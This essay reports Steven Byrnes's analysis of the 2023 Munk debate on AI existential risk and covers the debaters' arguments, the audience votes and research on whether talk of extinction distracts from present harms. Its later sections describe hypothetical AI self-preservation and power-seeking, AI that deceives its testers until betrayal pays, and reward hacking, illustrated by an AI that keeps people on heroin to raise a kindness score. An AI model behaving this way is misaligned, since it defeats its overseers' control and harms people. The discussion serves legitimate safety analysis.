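# Steven Byrnes on the 2023 Munk Debate about AI and existential risk

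## The debate of June 2023, the case for the resolution and the audience vote

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on the evening of 22 June 2023. Four scientists debated the resolution "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it, and Rudyard Griffiths, chair of the Munk Debates, moderated. Five days later, in *Munk AI debate* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to separate the points on which the four had talked past each other from their actual disagreements.

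Bengio and LeCun are old friends who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the speakers' posts at the time. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Tegmark did AI and physics research at MIT, and Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Tegmark was also a campaigner. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the organiser's listing for the evening, describes him as president of the Future of Life Institute and a leader of that spring's open letter for a moratorium on systems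 like ChatGPT.

ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns mainly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. Further training teaches it to answer questions. Nobody on the stage in 2023 thought such a model was human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual work people do, let alone superhuman AI, which would do that work better. The debaters disagreed about how soon either might come and whether people could control it. The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, or at least to stay under their control.

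In interviews he recorded with each speaker before the debate, which The Hub published in 2023, Griffiths explained "existential threat" (often "x-risk") as either the end of human civilisation or a setback so severe that civilisation never regains its course. On stage he read out a similar definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A disaster that killed one person in a hundred would be horrific but would probably not qualify.

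### The case for the resolution

In his interview, Tegmark starts from the idea that intelligence gives power, so people who build something far smarter than themselves may lose power to it. He credits this worry to Alan Turing, who, he says, wrote in 1951 that a gradual loss of control was the most likely outcome. He then names three routes to disaster.

The most familiar danger is an AI that relentlessly pursues a goal which does not match ours. Tegmark compares this to the way people have driven other species extinct, for example by cutting down the rainforest for money and killing off some of its animals as a by-product. Malicious use is a separate danger, because it remains even if engineers learn to make an AI obey its owner completely. Some people, such as mass shooters, want to kill as many others as they can, and an obedient superhuman AI would help them. Tegmark considers competition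 the most obvious danger and the least discussed. Companies that keep their human workers, and later their human chief executives, lose to companies that replace them with AI. Armies with human generals and countries with human governments lose in the same way. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or intending harm. Eventually people control nothing and do no work that the economy needs, and Tegmark thinks it "pretty obvious that that could end badly".

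These arguments all depend on AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, but their other assumptions differ, which matters when judging the replies. A reliable way of making AI obedient would solve the problem of mismatched goals but not those of malicious use and competition. The competition argument also doesn't establish extinction, since Tegmark never says what happens to people once they are superfluous. It may not have to, because a permanent loss of control over the future would arguably meet the definition that Griffiths used.

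In his opening statement, Tegmark also argued that the "blast radius" of technology has grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. He thought that refining a technology step by step, as LeCun recommends, might work for weaker inventions, but he did not trust it for something as powerful as superhuman intelligence. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected that he gave no credible mechanism for extinction. That seems a fair complaint about what he said on stage, where he listed things a superhuman AI could do, such as persuading people, starting companies and building robots, but did not describe a sequence of events that ends in catastrophe. He came closest in the interview, where he imagined someone setting an AI to design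 a biological weapon that kills everyone.

Tegmark thought the problem was urgent because of what companies were already doing. Researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to write code or teaching them to manipulate people, he said, and companies had ignored all of that advice under commercial pressure. As late as 2020, most AI researchers had thought machines were decades from mastering language. He also cited people who expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one, and those people were wrong. He proposed biology as a model for a remedy, because scientists there agreed to ban biological weapons and to leave human cloning alone, and a company must persuade a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it.

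Bengio began with misuse. He said in his interview that once many people can easily get access to AI smarter than humans, it is "almost certain" that someone with bad intentions, or a poor understanding of the machine, will give it instructions that could cause a major catastrophe.

Griffiths then asked Bengio the layman's question of why an AI would want to harm us at all. Bengio answered that an agent has to survive long enough to achieve its goal, so self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. An agent that means to survive has reason to control its environment, which includes people, so it may need to control them, please them or fool them. (AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general argument that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to stay running, gain resources and avoid being changed.) Bengio said that work in economics, and more than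 a decade of research on AI safety and on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, suggest that it is very hard to prevent such behavior by telling the machine exactly what we want. What the designers write down differs from what they mean, and the difference can grow. He added that evolution has given people guardrails that engineers may not manage to copy, so the minds they build could be hard to predict.

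This explains how an AI might come to work against people without malice. It does not show how strong the tendency would be in real systems. Bengio acknowledged this, saying there were many scenarios "that we don't fully understand", and he wanted researchers to study them.

He had changed his mind only in the preceding months, because of ChatGPT and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4. He was struck that the progress had come from more computing power and data, with no new scientific idea. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous in itself. He said it relied on something like intuition and lacked the deliberate reasoning that psychologists call System 2. Researchers might add that in a few years or a few decades. But he was nearly sure that engineers would eventually match the brain, because it is a biological machine, and digital machines would then have the advantage of sharing what they learn far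 faster than people can. He would worry even if that were 20 years away, because the world had done so little about climate change in several decades.

In his own interview, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem", comparable to making turbojets safe. He argued that people would build smarter systems step by step and would not give them any desire to dominate anyone. Mitchell said that current systems have no desires or agency of their own, and that modern society's many layers protect it against sudden shocks. She granted that AI could spread disinformation and magnify bias, but thought that talk of extinction could itself do harm.

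### The vote

The audience voted by phone before the opening statements, and 67% supported the resolution while 33% opposed it. 92% said the debate might change their minds. Griffiths called that figure extraordinary and possibly a record, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk...* (2023), a detailed account he wrote as a viewer of the recording. Each speaker then had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and the closing statements.

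The voting system failed at the end. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for now and promised ticket buyers a ballot by email. Von Wendt counted the hands he could see behind the stage and got almost a tie. The end of the video showed 61% for the resolution and 39% against, but a reader of von Wendt's account reported that the organiser later posted a tally of 64% to 36%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog report from the following week, put the swing at four points, while Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email.

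The significance of the swing depends on the missing number of voters. If one treats the two votes as independent random samples of *n* people each, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is √(0.67 × 0.33/*n* + 0.64 × 0.36/*n*). With 500 voters each time, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, so the reported swing is the size one would expect from chance alone. With 2,500 each time, it falls to 1.3 points, and chance would produce a swing this large in either direction only about once in 40 times.

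Many of the same people presumably voted both times, so the two votes were not independent and the true error would be smaller than these figures. Selective response is a worse problem, and a larger sample would not fix it. The people who return an emailed ballot may be the ones the debate swayed, or the ones who care most about the subject, and this could bias the result in either direction.

The net swing also does not show how many people switched. In a notice of 28 June promoting The Hub's report, Munk Debates (2023) stated that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but this does not follow from the net figure. If 9% of each camp had crossed over, the majority would have lost about six points and gained three, for the same net loss of three. Both teams would then have been equally persuasive, and the resolution would have lost ground simply because it had more supporters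 to lose. The safest reading is that roughly two-thirds of those who voted supported the resolution both before and after, and that neither team was clearly more persuasive.

### Two spectators

Von Wendt, who does outreach on AI safety and describes himself as heavily biased, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He thought they had the better arguments, drawn from years of alignment research, but presented them less effectively than their opponents presented theirs. In his view, LeCun and Mitchell relied on familiar rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology. He also speculated that the disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell had helped their side, because Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate.

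Byrnes concludes from this diagnosis that advocates should explain AI safety to the public more and confront the familiar rules of thumb directly instead of relying on logic. They should present a framework, such as instrumental goals combined with the orthogonality thesis (the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal). They should also field a mix of views, perhaps pairing Bengio with someone as alarmed as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and stay polite.

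Several commenters disagreed with von Wendt's account of the debate. One said Tegmark relied on straw men and appeals to authority, thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, and called the forum an echo chamber, but still came away closer to Bengio's view. Another thought Mitchell's confidence had helped her reputation, while von Wendt believed she had damaged it. The most substantial objection was to the framework von Wendt recommended, in which debaters open with the orthogonality thesis. A commenter who accepted the thesis pointed out that it shows only that dangerous AI is possible, which is very weak evidence that anyone will build it. A debater who opened with it would therefore still have to make most of the case.

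Von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions gave 10% to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was for superhuman AI arriving at all. It came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. The probability that superhuman AI causes a catastrophe is the probability that it arrives multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does, and Bengio had offered no figure for the second probability.

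The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and was firmly against the resolution both before and after it. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* (2023), he wrote that he found none of the four debaters convincing "because they were all too superficial". He thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised, and that their remaining disagreement was between optimism and pessimism, with no evidence to settle it. LeCun's appeal to trust the engineers did make him nervous about nearer-term problems.

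He then gave three objections that he said nobody on stage had raised. The first was that a superintelligent machine would have little reason to fight us, since war brings losses, most resources lie off the Earth, and a patient machine would keep its options open. The second was that the machine would face its own control problem, because any smarter successor it built might compete with it, so it would improve itself slowly or stop. The third was that if such machines destroy their makers and spread, we should see signs of alien ones, and we see none.

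Gans calls all of this speculation. In his first objection, he concedes that the machine might control us by other means, perhaps without our noticing. That would spare our lives but could still meet the definition of an existential threat. If he is right about self-improvement, we would have time to react, but that helps only if someone uses it. None of his three objections addresses Tegmark's worry that a person could order an obedient AI to kill.

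### Byrnes's post

Byrnes is on von Wendt's side of the question, and von Wendt commented on a draft of his post. Von Wendt wanted to know how his side could persuade better, but Byrnes, writing on 27 June, wanted to find out what the disagreement was about. He hoped that opponents of the resolution would find the result "interesting and not-too-annoying". In the post, he first lists five ways in which the speakers talked past each other. He then looks for cruxes, beliefs that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion, behind the positions of LeCun and Mitchell, and describes how he might try to shift them. He admits that the second part is to some extent an argument that LeCun and Mitchell are wrong.

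Byrnes mostly assumes that all four speakers were arguing in good faith, and adds, "Call me naïve." Von Wendt was less sure about LeCun, and wondered whether his job at Meta explained his optimism. But the search for cruxes only makes sense if Byrnes's assumption holds, because no argument about AI will persuade someone whose stated reasons are not their real ones.

In the post, Byrnes puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next 50 years at more than 10%. When a reader pressed him in the comments, he said that if he had to pick a number, it would be above 50% within 30 years. The two figures are compatible, but someone who read only the post would think him much less pessimistic than he is. He called the higher number just his opinion and said the question was hard to answer within a broad range. He was much firmer about the low end, writing that anyone who puts the risk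 below 1% over the next century has not thought about it carefully enough.

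## Five ways the speakers talked past each other

Byrnes starts with a confusion that he considered minor. LeCun argued that AI poses no existential threat because engineers will make it safe, whereas Bengio and Tegmark argued that people must admit the threat so that someone will make it safe. This confusion doesn't apply to Mitchell, who saw no such risk in the foreseeable future. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes compares the situation to fire in cities. Fires rarely spread through a whole city, because fire departments and fire codes stop them. An outside observer who takes the fire department for granted can reasonably call the problem small, while the fire chief, who can't take it for granted, thinks about the problem constantly.

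According to *Munk Debate on AI*, a spectator's notes on the evening, Bengio told LeCun on stage that proposing solutions means "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". That is true, but it doesn't decide the resolution, because LeCun could agree that AI needs safety work, as turbojets do, and still expect the work to succeed.

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the analogy doesn't fit LeCun, who thinks he knows roughly how to put the fires out. In the commenter's view, LeCun is like a fire chief who finds the job easy, arguing with one who finds it hard. Byrnes replied that LeCun sees even less of a problem than that. Humanity would go extinct if everyone jumped off a cliff at the same time, but nobody calls this an existential risk or campaigns against it, because it will never happen. Byrnes admitted this was a parody, but he thought LeCun saw extinction by AI in a similar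 way, as something ordinary people and institutions will avoid without special effort.

LeCun's interview with The Hub before the debate supports both readings. He called safe AI "a difficult, arduous engineering project", which sounds like a fire chief. He also said that nobody without bad intentions has any incentive to build dangerous machines. If engineers can't make AI safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it", just as people gave up on nuclear-powered cars. This second argument is much closer to the cliff, and it matters more to his case because it would protect us even if the engineering failed. Tegmark denies it, saying that competition will push companies and armies ahead regardless.

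Griffiths could have shown this by asking each speaker to estimate the danger both without any special effort to reduce it and with the effort they expect.

### Timelines and language models

The resolution mentions no date and no particular kind of AI, but by Byrnes's account all four speakers and the moderator kept arguing about both. He understood Bengio and Tegmark to think that superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, largely because of LLMs. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, but from other research, such as his own. Mitchell thought that LLMs and LeCun's programme would both fail, and that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. She didn't say how many years that covered.

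Byrnes's counterexample is a giant meteor that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2123. Everyone would call it an existential threat even though it was a century away. A commenter answered that people would accept the term only if several space agencies had independently published their calculations, and that no groups of similar standing exist for AI timelines. This is a fair point about certainty, but Byrnes was arguing only that "existential threat" doesn't mean "imminent".

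Byrnes had more complaints about his own side on this point than on any other. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that AI is only worth worrying about if it arrives within 20 years, though he wasn't sure Bengio believed this. Bengio's interview with Griffiths shows that he didn't. He said he did not know when superhuman AI would come, and that work on the danger should start now "whether it's three years or 30 years". But when Griffiths asked for the one thing listeners should remember, Bengio said that AI smarter than us could come "in just a few years", and he attributed his own change of mind to recent progress. Remarks like these may have created the impression, since a listener could easily conclude from them that the worry depends on the date.

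Byrnes calls these arguments unrelated to the resolution, which seems too strong. LeCun said in his interview that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if they reached human level. This didn't worry him because he expected people to replace them with designs that are easier to control. So someone who accepts LeCun's view of LLM safety, but expects LLMs to reach human level, has good reason to vote for the resolution.

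Dates can matter just as much, because two people can both accept an undated resolution while expecting very different timelines. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median worried participant ended up at a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The longer period can't explain all of that narrowing, because the wider set also included a halving of the population. But the groups also gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future,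 with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The confusion about LLMs continued after the debate. In the expert survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs. Adding "before 2100, from AI of any kind" to the resolution would have dealt with both problems.

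### Mood and association

The third complaint comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014). Alexander writes that philosophy textbooks describe arguments about facts, morality and policy. He then asks whether the reader is pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. Most people can answer, although the question fits none of those types. The question could be about a border, a wall, a bombing or control of a holy site, and he suspects that general sympathy for one side explains most people's answers to all of them.

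Alexander describes a game in which each player tries to influence this sympathy. One player ties a vague concept to admired people and good deeds, and the other ties it to hated people and atrocities. Whoever wins has an advantage in every later argument about facts or policies that carry the concept's name. His evidence is that most Americans opposed Obamacare but supported each of its components when someone explained them without using the word.

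Byrnes thought both sides did this, mostly by making real arguments in a way that also conveyed a mood. He gave no examples, but the interviews contain some. Tegmark compared sceptics to the characters in the film *Don't Look Up* who insist that everything will be fine. Mitchell said that calling your own AI powerful enough to destroy humanity is "great marketing", and LeCun called the sudden arrival of superintelligence "good sci-fi". All three also made substantive points, but these remarks don't show that the other side is wrong, since a company can profit from a true warning and sceptics can be right even if they sound like characters in a film.

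One commenter asked Byrnes whether we should weigh the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe against the chance that it prevents one. Byrnes wanted to estimate both but saw no reason to merge them into a single "yay AI versus boo AI" axis, which would hide some of the options. For example, if AI is dangerous but prevents even greater dangers, we should look for ways to make it safer without stopping it, and for ways to reduce the other dangers without AI.

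No rewording of the resolution would stop speakers from doing this, but a moderator could help by asking how much a remark about science fiction or marketing should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

### Policy

Byrnes also complained that all four speakers and Griffiths kept moving from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. He writes that people often hear "this is a big problem" as "the government should ban it", though these are different claims. He thinks alcoholism is a big problem, for example, but doesn't want Prohibition back. Similarly, he thought the existential risk from AI was very large but was weakly against a recently proposed ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new models.

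The speakers' views on regulation support Byrnes. Tegmark wanted AI companies to face something like drug approval, and Bengio called regulation "a huge part" of lowering the risk. Mitchell denied the threat but was also "very optimistic" about governments' attempts to regulate AI, so her view of regulation was a misleading guide to her view of extinction.

The two questions overlap in one way, since a speaker who expects governments to regulate AI well has a reason to think the risk is low. Predictions about policy therefore belong in the debate, even if policy recommendations don't.

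One remedy is to save recommendations for a separate round at the end. *Munk Debate on AI* instead suggests debating policy directly, with a resolution such as "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity". That might have produced a better debate, but it would have left open whether the threat is real.

### The distraction argument

According to Byrnes, Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that even talking about extinction is a dangerous distraction from AI's present harms, such as misinformation and bias. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a similar view from a *Nature* editorial published the month of the debate, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

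Byrnes treats the argument that existential risk distracts from present problems as a change of subject to cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide which most deserve money, work or attention. He has three replies. First, if this logic worked, everything would distract from everything else, and we could accuse people who worry about climate change of neglecting obesity. Second, present and future problems overlap, because the difficulty of inspecting what a large trained model is doing makes both harmful recommendation algorithms and out-of-control AI harder to deal with. Third, the argument assumes that the debate's resolution is false. Nobody needs to think about the risk if the chance is "1-in-a-gazillion", but if it is as high as he believes, it deserves attention even if that takes some away from other serious problems.

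*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, offers some support for the overlap. When the experts picked their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), centralization of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). These risks don't divide neatly into present harms and future catastrophes.

The reply about assuming the resolution false matters most for the debate, because whether talking about a danger is harmful has no bearing on whether the danger exists. But the reply doesn't refute Mitchell's advice. Someone who put the risk at 5% could still think that public talk of extinction does little to reduce it and takes time away from problems that lawmakers could fix now.

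A commenter defended prioritizing by arguing that it is reasonable to call it a mistake when a government spends billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives. Byrnes agreed that trade-offs exist and said he was as much in favour of cause prioritization as anyone. He had left this out of the post because he didn't think Mitchell was trying to compare causes that way. He suspected the argument was really political, since promoting a cause also raises the status of the people associated with it, and groups compete for status.

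He expanded on this in a post that September. He argued that nobody says talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same people usually complain about both. In his view, taking extinction seriously would mean admitting that people like Yudkowsky had been right and that critics like the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had been wrong, which would weaken the critics on every other issue too. A reader objected that to a sceptic, the two issues look more like police corruption and demonic possession of the police. A reformer who kept getting questions about demons would call them a distraction even without resenting a rival group. Byrnes answered that reformers who saw the demon-hunters as allies would be more diplomatic about it.

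The reader's account seems at least as good as Byrnes's. It explains why someone who finds the risk absurd would sincerely make the distraction argument, while Byrnes has to guess at motives, and he offers no evidence about Mitchell's. It also fits better with his own assumption that the speakers were arguing in good faith.

#### Evidence on distraction

In 2023 both sides mostly argued without data about whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. Grunewald (2023), who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, looked for evidence in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. He found that President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33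 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches about existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most present harms and the people who campaign against them, though searches about copyright fell slightly when interest in existential risk rose. He also reports that three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November were about subjects related to existential risk, which counts against his conclusion. He considers each piece of evidence weak by itself, and he admits that the simple causal model behind the search analysis is wrong.

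Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what harm AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be.

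The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first, 3,000 people) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
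| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second, 3,000 people), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Significance if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that favours Mitchell, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

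This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least not right away. It is less relevant to Mitchell's worry, because legislators and editors have limited time and have to choose between dangers, while a participant can rate them all highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, also concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which goes through the distraction argument premise by premise, allows that some distraction could occur when people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down present harms.

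Mitchell's claim that discussing extinction is a distraction deserved a separate debate on whether public discussion of it does more harm than good. In this debate, Griffiths could have asked her whether she would still call it a distraction if the chance of extinction were 10%.

### The missing probability

Byrnes's list leaves out an ambiguity that may have mattered more than some of those he includes. The resolution doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before AI "poses" a threat. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying on stage, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both would be right if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten million.

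Griffiths told Mitchell beforehand that the organisers had purposely set "a high bar" by choosing the word "existential". That word set a high bar for how bad the outcome must be, but Tegmark's wording set almost no bar for how likely it must be. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates a related trap with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer, but if they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. Similarly, a speaker who argues that AI could destroy us and one who argues that it won't may have the same evidence and not disagree.

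Ordinary usage doesn't set a threshold either. Byrnes cites an estimate that the chance of extinction from a natural asteroid or comet in the next century is about one in a million, yet people still call asteroids an existential threat. One of his commenters calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who dismisses the danger needs to be very sure. Another had warned that this reasoning approaches "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss can justify almost anything.

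The choice of threshold can change which side a person is on. Some of the sceptics recruited by Rosenberg and colleagues regarded their own low estimates as worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A better resolution might have been: "Given the safety work and regulation we expect, AI of any kind has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100." Tegmark and LeCun would then have had to disagree about something definite, because this wording specifies the safety effort, the date, the technology and the probability.

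### Formats meant to expose cruxes

Others have tried changing the format instead of the wording. In *Anti-Debate*, the podcast host Liv Boeree (April 2026) presented a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 forecast, and Dean Ball, the lead author of America's AI Action Plan. She asked them whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. They first debated in the usual way, and then each had to give the strongest version of the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for a synthesis or a new solution.

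Attacking your own case in public should make it harder to rely on mood, and restating your opponent's case should show whether you understand it. But the question was about policy from the start, so the format didn't test whether two people can agree on the size of a risk. Boeree called the format "still experimental" and asked viewers for feedback, including which speaker they found more compelling.

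Liron Shapira has hosted the show *Doom Debates* since 2024. After debating the economist Robin Hanson, he said that he doesn't try to win or to convince his guest, and only looks for the crux. He found a clear one in how he and Hanson measure AI progress. Hanson looks at the share of jobs that machines take over, and thinks people might still do some jobs better in 2100. Shapira looks at how many domains AI has entered and how well it performs in them. In a later talk, Shapira said instead that he asks guests why their probability of doom isn't above 50%, like his, and tries to change their minds. The show notes for *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* call one student's move from 3% to 8% one of the biggest changes ever seen on the show, which, if true, means that most guests barely change their estimates.

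No one appears to have published measurements of how either format affects speakers or audiences. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* describes informal trials but gives only the organiser's impressions. He thought two firmly moderated debates, one with Kokotajlo and one with Ball, were "okay but not great" because both took a long time to reach the substance. He came to think that the most important thing is a well-informed questioner who insists on answers.

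Rosenberg and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave 22 participants eight weeks to search for cruxes. By the end, the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't explain their remaining disagreement. Yet the worried group's median risk estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes they found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the format contributed to the small changes in the medians. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk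 since GPT-4.

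## The disagreement with Yann LeCun: how hard it is to build obedient AI

LeCun is confident because of how he expects people to build AI. In his interview with The Hub, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had invented them. Engineers later put enormous effort into making jet engines reliable, and people now fly without worrying. He expected AI to develop the same way. People would start with systems much less intelligent than themselves, keep them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) where they could turn the program off, and gradually make them smarter, so superhuman AI would not suddenly appear the day somebody switched on a machine.

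He also rejected the idea that an intelligent machine will want to dominate us. In his view, people seek dominance because evolution made us a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans have no such desire, and the smartest humans generally aren't the ones who want to lead. He concluded that engineers can leave the desire out, and that people would abandon any design that still proved dangerous, as they did the nuclear-powered car.

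LeCun expected that good people, being more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI than people with bad intentions. His example was social media, where companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He considered LLMs unsafe, but bet that systems able to reason and plan would replace them within five years.

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that LLMs are a dead end, that human-level AI will probably look something like LeCun's proposed design, and that kind AI is probably possible in principle. He thinks they mainly disagree about whether LeCun knows, at least in outline, how to make such an AI subservient. LeCun believes he does, but Byrnes believes that LeCun's design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests and doesn't care what happens to people.

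Several of LeCun's other arguments depend on who is right about this. Good people can use powerful AI against bad people only if the AI does what they want. If nobody knows how to build an obedient one, a government with more money and more computers gets a more powerful machine that it can't control. Even with obedient AI, defence has to keep up with attack. That is harder with a virus, which nobody can delete from the people who have already caught it, than with a post that a company can delete minutes after it appears.

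### What LeCun's AI would want

Byrnes had explained his technical reasons a month before the debate, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In the 2022 paper named in that title, LeCun sketches an AI with several parts, loosely inspired by the brain. One part, the world model, predicts what will happen if the AI takes a given action. Another proposes sequences of actions, and a third assigns a cost C(s) to each predicted state s. The AI looks for the actions that minimize the total cost, C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where s₁, …, s_T are the predicted states.

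The cost comes from two modules. The intrinsic cost measures how uncomfortable the AI is at a given moment, and the AI can't change this module by learning. The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost of situations that the AI hasn't reached yet. LeCun wrote that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", but he gave only examples of what engineers might put in it. A robot might feel pain when something strains its body, hunger when its battery runs low, and curiosity about new situations. It might also enjoy people's company and praise, and find their pain unpleasant.

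Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would each give the AI a reason to escape human control. If it dislikes a low battery and realises people might not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them or, better still, to secure its own power supply. If it dislikes pain, it has a reason to make sure nobody can hurt it. A curious AI does better if it doesn't need permission to explore. This is instrumental convergence, which Bengio had explained to Griffiths using the example of self-preservation. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

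LeCun's point about orangutans doesn't answer this argument. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, but the AI that Byrnes describes has no such wish. It wants a full battery, and power over people is one way to get it. The argument applies to any agent that has goals and can plan how to achieve them, which includes LeCun's design. But it doesn't show how often an agent's reason to seek power would outweigh its reasons not to. For example, a robot whose owners reliably recharge it would find it much easier to ask than to seize the power supply.

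Byrnes argues that removing the three drives may not work, because an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give it reasons to gain resources. Treating the AI well may not be enough either. People feel hunger and pain and still make good colleagues, but most people are also kind. Byrnes points out that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, and being treated kindly doesn't make them kind. They may cooperate to win your trust and then betray you when the situation changes. LeCun plans to test each system before building a smarter one, but an AI that cooperates only as a means to an end will pass the tests for as long as passing them is useful to it.

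### A score for kindness

Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write the social drives. LeCun's paper covers them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation, and he admits LeCun may have meant something else. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame out of ten on five questions: is the robot interacting with people, are the people nearby happy, is it in their company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? Engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the answers, with pain counting against the total, then freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

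Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them morphine and heroin until, in their delirium, they keep thanking it. To see the problem, weight the questions equally and add up the ratings instead of averaging them:

score = interaction + joy + company + praise − pain

| Situation | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good day | 6 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
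| People kept on heroin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

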